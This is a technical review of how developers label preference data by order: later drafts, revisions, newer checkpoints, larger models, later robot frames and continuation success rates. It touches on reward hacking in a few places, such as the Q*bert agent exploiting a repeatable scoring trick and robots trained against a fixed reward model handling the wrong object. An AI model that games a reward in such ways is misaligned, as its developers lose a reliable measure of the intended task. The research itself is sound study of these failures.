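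These accuracies limit how often a "later is better" label could have been right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and it kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. Even if every changed answer had gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the later answer would have been right in at most 48% of those pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 problems. Only the 4.5% of its first answers that were wrong could have been corrected, so the label would have been right in at most 29% of the pairs where correctness changed.

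The limit is also 29% for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different option. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. After one round on the same test, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.0% to 81.5% with two of the review prompts and to 74.5% with a third.

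The earlier gains had two other explanations. One is that some studies stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the reference answer, so revision could never make a correct answer wrong. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, which means that it corrected about 35% of its wrong answers. Labeling later drafts from this procedure as better would be right whenever correctness changed, but only because the reference answer, which came from outside the model, determined when to stop.

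In another study, a model had to write text that met a set of constraints, and the request to revise contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues reran that experiment, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Preference pairs from the original setup might well have had mostly correct labels, but they would have taught the policy to follow instructions that the developer could have included in the first prompt.

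Those models were from 2023, and developers have since trained models specifically to revise. In *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured their accuracy before and after three rounds of revision. Revision made little difference for versions trained with ordinary DPO. One went from 35.1% to 34.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 66.3% to 66.6% on GSM8K. A version trained only to imitate good answers started much lower on MATH, at 18.2%, and rose to 29.5%. This larger gain is consistent with a weak model having many wrong answers to correct.

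The ARIES method also trains the model to revise answers. The model sees a prompt with the rejected answer from an existing preference pair and learns to produce the chosen one. After the first stage of this training, revision raised accuracy on MATH from 32.8% to 45.5%. In the most accurate version, revision raised it only from 48.7% to 50.1%. Zeng and colleagues think the gains level off because the model had no training specific to mathematics. Having fewer wrong answers to correct would also reduce the gains, and the accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

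### Training on the last draft over the first

Zeng and colleagues also tested the labelling rule directly. Their model wrote four successive answers to each of 5,000 prompts. In one version, they always labelled the fourth answer as chosen and the first as rejected. In the other, a separately trained reward model scored all four, and they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained on the pairs and repeated the procedure with 10,000 new prompts.

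The results come from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and the win rate is corrected for answer length. The starting model won 19.1% of comparisons when it answered directly. Two rounds of training on order labels raised this to 28.4%, and two rounds on the reward model's labels raised it to 45.0%. Order labels therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that the reward model's labels did. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm from wrong labels, because the reward model both corrected the order and picked the two drafts that were furthest apart, and wider differences can make training more effective.

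In this experiment, the gain from order labels depended on an ability to revise that the model had already learned from other labels. Before using the rule, Zeng and colleagues had trained the model to revise, using 30,000 existing preference pairs and a larger data set from the imitation stage. Models without that training made their answers worse when they revised. The strongest of them, trained with repeated rounds of DPO, fell from 29.6% to 23.7% on Arena-Hard, another comparison against a fixed opponent. The rule would probably have mislabelled many of that model's pairs.

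The order labels also became less useful between the first and second rounds. The benefit of revision shrank under order labels but grew under the reward model's labels, as measured by the same reward model on held-out prompts. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise. That is a better explanation here than first drafts improving and leaving less to revise, because the policy trained on the reward model's labels improved more and did not show the decline.

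### When revision improves one quality at the expense of another

Whether a later draft is better can depend on who judges it. An early and influential example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' method for making a model less harmful without human labels for harm. They gave a helpful model prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Four times per prompt, the model criticised its own answer according to a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, then rewrote it.

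Bai and colleagues scored the successive versions with reward models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, as did the score from a reward model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness, but the score for helpfulness alone fell. They caution that reward models become less reliable at high scores. They also read samples and found that the first revision had removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was harder to see.

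The developers wanted some loss of helpfulness, since the most helpful answer to the wifi request is also harmful. Labeling the later draft as better would have been right for many of these pairs. But the set contains no harmless requests where a less helpful answer is simply worse, so a reward model trained on these pairs alone could learn to mark down helpful detail everywhere.

Bai and colleagues trained a model to imitate the revisions instead of labeling them as better than the earlier drafts. Their final reward model learned from about 183,000 comparisons in which a model judged which of two new answers was more harmless, and about 135,000 in which people judged helpfulness, which the revisions had reduced.

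The loss went further with a smaller model. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford course report by Zhang, describes an earlier attempt to apply the method to Llama 3-8B. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the score on MT-Bench dropped from 6.05 to 5.46, and the final model collapsed. MT-Bench tests general conversation, so the model had lost more than its willingness to help with harmful requests. The pipeline also trained on preference labels from a model, so the revisions may not be the only cause.

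Revision can also sacrifice accuracy for efficiency. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. Records of their runs contain failed searches and repeated checks. To shorten the records, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark which steps produced a fact that a later step needed. The mildest edit removes steps whose results no other step used. Stronger edits merge parallel searches into one step, and in some versions a language model then rewrites the merged reasoning to read naturally.

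Each preference pair consists of a shortened record, marked as chosen, and its original, marked as rejected. Both end in the same answer, so correctness never differs within a pair. In the earlier calculation, this means a and b are both zero, and all the training signal comes from how the agent reached its answer.

DPO on these pairs, starting from a model trained to imitate the original records, cut the text per question by 77% to 81%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 2.3 points for four of the five kinds of edit and rose by 0.5 points for the other. Some changes on individual benchmarks were larger. Accuracy on MMSearch, which tests searching, fell by 4 to 11 points across all five kinds of edit. On a set of very hard questions, it rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points.

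The agent shortened its work much more than the examples did. In a comparison of the training records, the mildest edit removed 18% of the messages, but the model trained on those pairs used 52% fewer messages. A weak KL penalty would be expected to let training amplify a consistent difference between the two sides of each pair, and the training used β = 0.1. Part of the drop may also come from fewer runs looping until they hit the step limit. The pairs contain no example of an agent that stopped searching too early and got the answer wrong, so nothing in them discourages that mistake, which may explain the losses on MMSearch.

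Training diverged on pairs from a baseline called Critical-Path, in which a language model deleted steps it considered redundant without using the map of which step needed which. When the same starting model trained on these pairs, its runs overflowed the available context. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pairs pushed the model too far from the kind of text it normally produces. The same pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points when training started from a model that had first learned to imitate the Critical-Path records, which had a lower initial accuracy of 44.3%. A later version's usability as the chosen output therefore depends partly on how close it is to what the policy already writes.

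Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the most mildly shortened records, without preference training. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.0%, and the amount of text fell by 30%. Preference training with DPO shortened the text more but lowered accuracy for this kind of edit.

### Keeping a revision only if its score rises

A developer can reduce the damage by discarding bad revisions before making pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO; Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. If a solution scores below 0.4, the model that wrote it tries to repair local mistakes without changing its overall approach. The method keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the version before it. Revision stops at a score of 0.6 or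 after five rounds.

The threshold also helps by restricting revision to weak solutions, which keeps p low. The repair-and-damage formula gives the best labels when p is low. Mohsin and colleagues report that 87.8% of attempts succeeded within three rounds, with most final scores between 0.6 and 1.

That success rate is inflated because it depends on the same judge that selected the solutions. Suppose a solution deserves 0.5 but the judge mistakenly gives it 0.35, which is below the threshold, and the model then rewords it without fixing anything. The judge's next score will probably be closer to 0.5, so the rule keeps the reworded copy as an improvement. Allowing up to five rounds gives such errors more chances to get through. The judge's scores track correctness well overall, with a correlation of 0.85 against the true answers, but that doesn't show how often the judge correctly ranks two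 versions of the same solution.

This matters most for small differences. About a quarter of the pairs for this stage of training have scores less than 0.15 apart. Mohsin and colleagues include them on purpose so that the model learns to detect subtle improvements, but these are also the pairs whose ranking a small scoring error is most likely to reverse.

CU-DPO raised accuracy on familiar types of mathematics problems by up to 6.6 points. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the keep-if-better rule, because 3,150 of the 5,830 training pairs involved no revision. Those pairs came from an earlier stage that taught the model to choose among eight solution strategies.

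### Older versions of the model as the rejected side

A developer can also apply the rule to versions of a model by having last month's version and this month's version answer the same question, then labeling the newer version's answer as better. This assumes that training has improved the model on that prompt.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses older and newer versions of a model to solve a problem with training it on its own answers. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the best (chosen) and the worst (rejected). As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds.

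A small gap between the chosen and rejected answers weakens DPO because each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. If the answers are nearly the same, these two changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the difference between the two changes is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers.

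Their remedy has two steps in each round:

- The current model and the original model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the original model's worst, unless the current model wrote something that scored as low or lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
- The future model writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the updated pairs, and the developers discard the temporary model.

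This method uses version order to find candidate answers, but it selects each pair using the current model's scores and keeps the pair only if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. An old answer that the model rates highly is therefore not rejected just because it is old.

With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. Most of the gain came from the old answers, since four rounds of training without the future model reached 29.1%. Replacing the model's own scores with those of a stronger outside judge improved both methods further, which suggests that better labels still mattered once the gap was wide.

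Widening the gap between versions also widens any difference in style. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers were about 10% longer than under ordinary self-rewarding. The 3-billion-parameter model's plain win rate rose from 3.4% to 8.2%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 3.37% to 3.41%, so almost all of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. The larger models kept most of their advantage after the correction. The method also needs ordinary self-rewarding to produce at least some improvement, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because otherwise the old answers are no worse than the new ones.

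*SePPO* (2024) applies a similar idea to image generators. The usual training data are pairs of images, one of which people preferred. SePPO keeps only the preferred images and replaces the rejected ones with samples from earlier checkpoints, saved versions of the model from the same training run. It therefore doesn't need paired human labels, but the preferred images still come from outside the model.

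An earlier checkpoint can produce an excellent image, and a rule that always rejected the earlier sample would train the model away from good outputs. SePPO therefore tests whether the earlier sample is worse. It scored higher than all previous approaches on the text-to-image benchmarks its developers used. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses SePPO as a baseline, attributes SePPO's advantage over standard DPO for images to training samples that better reflect what the model currently produces.

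### Pairs from a weaker and a stronger model

Answers from old checkpoints are useful as rejected examples because they are worse than the chosen ones, and the absolute quality of the chosen answers may not matter. Geng, Ivison and colleagues propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it could write itself.

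Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 headings before training. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Imitating the chosen answers would have lowered the average, and a model trained by imitation on those answers did drop to 4.4. The DPO model instead averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1.

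This supports the hypothesis and is also an extreme case of a policy overshooting its chosen examples. If each revision of a bus report adds one heading, a policy trained on the drafts could likewise overshoot and add more headings than any draft has.

In a test closer to real quality, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small, but the drop with reversed labels shows that not all DPO training would have helped.

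Model size is a noisy label because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. On GSM8K, the larger model is right 83.7% of the time and the smaller one 75.7%. If their successes were independent, the larger model would be the correct one in about 62% of the pairs where exactly one was right. The true figure is probably higher because both models tend to fail on the same hard problems, which leaves fewer such pairs but the same eight-point difference in accuracy.

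Geng and colleagues then tried the rule at full scale. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model whose developers collected answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept its starting model and prompts, but took every chosen answer from a single 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from one half that size, without scoring any of them. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. They found that the chosen answers only had to be about as good as those of the model being trained. Beyond that, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

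Labels based on model size have an advantage over labels based on draft order because developers have already tested the larger and smaller models on questions with known answers, so they know which is stronger before they make any pairs. One measurement supports hundreds of thousands of labels. Developers can run the same check on two checkpoints, or on an agent's first and last drafts, but the result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested and only until the policy changes.

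## Treating later moments of a task as better

Draft order compares whole attempts, but developers in robot learning apply the same idea within a single attempt. In a recording of a robot at work, they label each later moment as closer to success than each earlier one. A ten-second recording sampled once a second gives 45 preference pairs without anyone watching it. Some methods skip the pairs and train the reward model to predict how much of the recording has elapsed, so the frame at second 6 of 10 gets the target 0.6. Either way, the reward model learns to score every moment, which gives a policy far more feedback than a single score at the end of a run.

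The rule works on successful recordings because they start with the task undone and end with it complete. When a robot moves a cup from the sink to a shelf, a late frame usually shows more of the work done than an early one. The labels are most reliable for frames that are far apart, since two neighbouring frames may only show the robot hesitating.

### Where time and progress separate

During a stall nothing changes, but the label still ranks the later frame higher. A reward model that is given only single frames can learn little from such pairs. If it is also given each frame's position in the recording, it can match all of these labels from that position alone.

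Necessary backward moves cause a different problem. A robot that misses its grasp has to pull back before it tries again. If the run succeeds, ranking the retreat above the missed grasp is reasonable. But a picture of the arm pulling back looks much like one of the arm approaching, which has an early label in the same recording. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a score learned from time can credit a retreat whether or not it serves the task. A score based on resemblance to the goal can instead treat a useful retreat as a setback.

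The rule does most harm when the robot undoes its own progress. Suppose it places the cup correctly at second 6, then knocks it to the floor at second 8. The label still ranks second 10 above second 6. If the cup gets steadily closer to its place until second 6, and a cup on the floor is worse than anything before it, then 20 of the 45 labels are right, 21 are wrong, and four rank moments that don't really differ.

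Adding successful recordings does not correct this, because such a score measures how typical a frame is of late moments, and a fallen cup is typical of them. Suppose the robot places the cup at second 6 in all 100 recordings, leaves it there in 80, and knocks it down at second 8 in the other 20. Only those 20 recordings show the cup both on the shelf and on the floor, and in every pair of frames that contrasts the two, the floor frame comes later and is ranked higher. Training on elapsed time gives the same ranking, because frames with the cup on the floor have an average target of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for frames with the cup on the shelf.

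### Ranking a learner's runs by training time

Learning a reward from ordered recordings is older than the current robot models. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method for training agents that do better than the examples they learn from. T-REX starts with recordings ranked from worst to best, 12 for each video game in the experiments. A neural network scores each moment of a clip, and T-REX adds up the scores. It then trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss on these totals, so that clips from better recordings score higher.

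For most games, Brown and colleagues took the clip from the better recording at a point no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoided comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and it encouraged a reward that rises as a game goes on. They also masked the on-screen score and the number of lives left, which the network could have used as shortcuts.

When the recordings were ranked by true score, the trained agents beat the best recording in seven of eight games. Brown and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true score, and the two matched well in five games but less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the reward model had learned to give higher rewards to long games that ended without a clear win or loss. In Q\*bert, the agent still scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recording, because it found a repeatable way to score points by luring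 an enemy off the edge. High scores after training are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the intended reward.

In one variant, Brown and colleagues recorded three simulated robots as they learned to move forward, and ranked the recordings by when in training they were made instead of by score. The table shows how far the robots travelled. Each stage uses a different selection of recordings, and higher stages use better ones.

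| Robot and stage | Best recording | Trained on true ranking | Trained on time ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The time ranking did better than the true ranking in four of the eight rows and beat the best recording in seven. But the learner had practised with the true reward, so its later runs were better because of information the labelling rule does not supply. The true reward also determined which recordings went into each stage. An agent that practised with a faulty reward would produce an equally orderly sequence, but its later runs might be worse.

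T-REX can tolerate some wrong labels. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings in the Hopper ranking, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. For comparison, they had crowd workers judge pairs of game videos, and the majority label matched the true score 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game.

### Ranking runs by injected noise

D-REX, a follow-up method, doesn't need a learner that improves. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations. They then deliberately degrade its behaviour by replacing a share of its actions with random ones, and rank runs with less noise higher. They used 20 noise levels with five runs each for the simulated robots, and five levels with 20 runs each for the video games.

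The ranking assumes that more noise means worse performance. Brown and colleagues tested this using the true reward and found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. Their plots show what they call a relatively strong correlation between learned and true reward in most tasks. Agents trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs for each. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored 973 and the best demonstration scored 188. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

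Noise can also end a game early, so the reward model might have learned only that longer games are better. Brown and colleagues checked this by training agents with a reward of 1 for every moment they stayed in the game. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay dispute the assumed link between noise and performance. A ranking treats every increase in noise as a drop in quality, but performance may hardly change over one range of noise and fall sharply over another. They therefore fit a curve of estimated performance against noise and train the reward model to predict its values. Two noise levels with nearly equal performance then get nearly equal targets, whereas D-REX would rank one above the other. They also found that rewards learned from D-REX's noisy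 runs were brittle in situations those runs did not cover.

Fitting a curve doesn't solve the problems with the noise itself. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the damage depends on whether the random actions fall at critical moments. A random movement matters little while a robot is crossing an empty table but can ruin a grasp. They add that noisy runs show only some of the ways to do a task badly. Their method instead degrades runs systematically, and the rewards it learned correlated with the true reward at least as well as those of the earlier method. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also questions whether performance falls steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

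### Why a clock passes the usual test

Developers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise in the same order as the frames. They usually compute this measure, called value-order correlation (VOC), on successful recordings. A VOC of 1 means the scores perfectly match the frame order.

Liang and colleagues evaluated elapsed time as if it were a reward model. It got a perfect VOC of 1.000 without using the video, and every real model they tested scored lower. *RoboValue* (2026) raises the same objection, that a model can do well on successful runs by raising its score with time, whatever happens to the task. In the recording of the fallen cup, a clock would again get 1, while scores that followed the cup correctly would have a rank correlation with time of −0.31.

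The test also shares the labels' assumption that later frames are better. If a reward model is trained to predict frame order on successful runs and then tested on frame order in other successful runs, the test can't reveal where that assumption fails. A high VOC shows that the model has learned its labels, but the labels may be wrong.

### Testing on runs that go wrong

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to separate progress from elapsed time. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot, including failures that the robots' policies produced on their own. People checked when each condition of a task became true and when the robot undid it, and a program turned these events into a reference score that can fall.

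The benchmark has four contrast suites:

- *Action–Effect* has robots that make the right motion without the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- *Semantic/Ordered Constraint* has work that is well executed but wrong, such as a product placed in the wrong basket.
- *Persistence/Reversal* compares achievements that last with achievements that the robot later undoes, as with the cup.
- *Visibility* shows the same run from a camera that captures the decisive moment and from one that does not.

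Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, counting different sizes of the same model separately. Nineteen are specialised robot models, and the rest are general models, mostly vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. The evaluators had to classify progress as rising or falling over each one-second step in which the reference changed. About 90% of these steps were rises, so the falls are the harder test.

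The table's four middle columns give the F1 score for detecting falls in each suite. F1 combines the share of real falls that a model detects with the share of its predicted falls that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well final scores rank whole runs of the same task. A tau of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol saw each video's frames in order.

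| Evaluator | VOC | Action–Effect | Constraint | Reversal | Visibility | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.314 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.473 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 | 0.205 | 0.261 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.208 | 0.572 |
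| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 | 0.291 | 0.695 |

The constraint suite was the hardest. Liang and colleagues scored 26 evaluators on it, and 19 did worse than always answering "rising" on F1 averaged over rises and falls. The best result for falls was VLAC-Cut's 0.229. A dropped object looks like a setback, but a product in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. When general vision-language models were given the whole video in order, they detected 12% to 39% of the falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement in the wrong spot.

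The reversal column looks better, but it covers every fall in those videos. Across the benchmark, 92% of falls end a failed attempt or follow a drop or failed release. Only 66 falls, from seven runs, match the case of the cup, where a robot loses something it had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of them, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. Seven runs are too few to rank the models firmly.

In the visibility suite, the less informative camera lowered the average F1 of 24 of the 26 evaluators. Liang and colleagues also had seven general vision-language models judge whether progress rose or fell between successive frames in 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. Six of the seven answered "rise" for 55% to 99% of the steps. The instructions allowed no third answer, so the models had to guess at times, but their guesses leaned towards progress.

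Liang and colleagues conclude that moment-by-moment scores follow the progression of a run more closely than the state of the task. They also tested this directly on 131 runs that had setbacks or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more with elapsed time than with the reference on most of these runs. But the differences were often small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The evaluators' failures to detect specific kinds of setback are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

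### Why final scores do better

The same models can be useful for choosing between whole runs. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues picked the run with the highest final score. This was the most complete run in 85% of tasks using GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and 75% using Flora-Rewarder's, compared with 44% for a random choice. They also ranked all runs by final score and kept the top tenth. Every run selected using Robometer's scores was fully complete, as were 93% of those selected using RoboReward's, compared with 47% for a random selection.

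RoboReward was the worst of the specialised models at detecting falls, but it still filtered runs well. One reason is that final scores compare runs that have all ended. An evaluator that relied only on elapsed time would give these runs the same score, so ranking them requires other information.

Reward models differ in how well their final scores separate failed runs from completed ones. Liang and colleagues measured the share of failed runs in the first two suites that scored at least as high as a typical completed run of the same task. It was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for the larger VLAC model. A developer would need to test the particular model before using it to select training data.

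Reward hacking makes training a policy on moment-by-moment scores riskier than selecting runs. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model increased both successful runs and runs where the robot handled the wrong object.

### Shuffling the frames and hiding their position

One fix is to hide the order of the frames from the model. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced GVL, which shows a general vision-language model the frames in random order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each one. *ROVER* (2025) explains that when such models see the frames in order, they often ignore what the robot does and report steadily rising progress. Without shuffling, GVL's estimates collapsed onto a few rising lines. A model can therefore pick up the assumption that later is better from its general training, even without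 time-order labels.

VOC is a fairer test for GVL because the model isn't given the order of the frames, so it can't score well by counting them. On part of the RT-1 robot data set, GVL's average VOC was 0.74. When the model scored each frame without the others for comparison, the average was −0.08.

Liang and colleagues ran GVL with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. With shuffled frames, it detected 42% of falls, but only 17% of the falls it predicted were real. With the frames in order and a different prompt, it detected 20% of falls, and 69% of its predicted falls were real. Its F1 for falls was 0.240 with shuffled frames and 0.305 with ordered ones. Shuffling seems to weaken the assumption of steady progress but also to produce many false alarms, although the change of prompt may explain part of the difference.

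*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses another method to hide a frame's time from the reward model. Video models usually receive a code with each frame that gives its position in the sequence, and a reward model trained on time labels could base its predictions on that code alone. ReWiND attaches the code to the first frame only. The labels still come from time, though, so a cup on the floor would get a high target if it appeared only in late frames.

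### Adding examples of lost progress

ReWiND also changes the labels by playing parts of successful recordings backwards and giving the reversed frames falling progress scores. The reward model can then be trained on examples of lost progress without anyone having to record a failure. Zhang and colleagues report that the full method did twice as well as the alternatives at adapting to new tasks in simulation, and improved the performance of already trained two-armed robots fivefold. These gains come from the whole system, which includes a pretrained policy, so they don't show how much the reversed clips contributed.

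A reversed recording differs from a real accident. A clip of a cup being placed correctly, played backwards, shows the gripper closing around the cup and carrying it away from the shelf. In a real accident, the arm brushes the cup and it falls while the gripper is empty. Liang and colleagues point out more generally that real setbacks unfold forwards in time. A reward model trained on reversed clips might learn to recognise backward motion but still miss real accidents.

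World Value Models, as Liang and colleagues describe them, start from elapsed time and then keep, repeat or reverse chunks of a recording. Repeated frames add examples of stalls, which reversal alone does not provide. If the robot appears to stand still for three seconds, the label stays level for that time. The developers also assembled a test set of 800 runs with hesitation and retries. Liang and colleagues did not include ReWiND or World Value Models among their 27 evaluators, so their benchmark does not directly test how well either one detects real setbacks.

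Recordings of real failures include actual accidents, but someone has to mark what went wrong. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses recordings labelled as successes or failures, with marks where the robot retried. The last frame of a failed run gets a progress target of 0. In the cup example, this corrects the score at second 10, but the success-or-failure label alone doesn't show that the loss happened at second 8 rather than second 3. Marking that moment takes human judgement, which is an external anchor.

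VLAC-Cut, the model from *HELP* (2026), learned from recordings that contain failures, lost progress and recoveries, with annotations that allow progress to decrease. Among the specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera, it was the best overall at detecting drops in progress, with an F1 of 0.272. It still missed most cases where something already achieved was lost, so the training data may need to include real failures of that kind.

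Developers can also train a separate output to recognise whether the task is finished. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) combines such an output with a progress score. It reports results on the *HELP* test set, which includes failed grasps, drops and recoveries. Its model scored 0.77 on whether progress rises and falls in the right order, against 0.73 for GVL with GPT-6-Sol. It scored 0.82 on recognising whether the final state was complete, against 0.50 for GVL.

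## Judging a step by what follows from it

One way to judge a moment in a system's work is to have the system continue from it several times and count the successes. This is a more direct test than labeling the moment by its order in time, which doesn't check what followed. When the output is text, these moments are usually reasoning steps, and a reward model that scores steps is called a process reward model.

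Suppose the council asks how much it would save over ten years by replacing 12 diesel buses, which each cost £40,000 a year to run, with electric buses that each cost £25,000. The right answer is £1.8 million. The agent's first step is "Each electric bus saves £15,000 a year". To label this step, a developer has a model continue from it eight times and compares each final figure with £1.8 million. If three of the eight match, the *soft label* is 3/8, or 0.375. The *hard label* is "good", because one match is enough.

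Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 14% and 69%. The developer can also turn the counts into preference pairs, but these are noisy too. If one step leads to success 50% of the time and another 30%, comparing eight continuations of each will rank the steps correctly in 72% of cases, produce a tie in 14% and reverse the order in 14%.

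### Rescued errors and wasted good steps

More continuations would reduce this noise, but two other errors would remain.

A wrong step can be labelled "good" because a later step corrects it. Suppose the agent writes "Each electric bus saves £25,000 a year", and one continuation in ten corrects the mistake. The chance that at least one of eight continuations does so is 57%, so the hard label for this wrong step is more often "good" than "bad".

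A correct step can also get the label "bad" because the continuations from it fail. The agent may correctly find the saving of £15,000 and then forget to multiply it by ten years. If only one continuation in ten solves the rest of the problem, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is mislabelled.

In both cases the success rate is 10%, so the labels can't distinguish the two steps. With 64 continuations, nearly every step of either kind would get the hard label "good" and a soft label near 0.1.

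### A forecast about one policy

The label estimates the chance that a particular model will succeed if it continues from the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a process reward model's intended task, judging whether the step itself is correct. Continuation labels are training data for a value model, which predicts eventual success.

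A step's success rate can change when the policy changes, even if the step stays the same. Suppose four calculations remain after a sound step and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. The step's success rate is then 41%. If training raises the accuracy of each calculation to 95%, the success rate rises to 81%. Wrong steps may also get higher labels, since a stronger model may notice and correct more mistakes. A developer who reuses old labels is therefore training the reward model on the earlier policy's success rates.

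How often a step leads to a correct answer also depends on its position in the solution. At 80% accuracy per calculation, a sound step with one calculation left leads to a correct answer about twice as often as one with four left. Comparing an early step with a late one from the same solution would therefore mostly reward lateness, as time-order labels do. Comparing two alternatives for the same position is safer.

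Sometimes the developer wants a forecast. If only the final figure counts, a clever method that the agent can rarely finish is worse than a plodding one that it usually can. But if the council will read the reasoning, or reuse it next year with new prices, a wrong step is still a fault even if it happened to lead to the right figure.

### Choosing an answer and finding an error

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of these labels in *Math-Shepherd*. They sampled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model generate eight continuations from each step, so a ten-step solution needed up to 80. They trained on hard labels for convenience and scored each solution by its weakest step.

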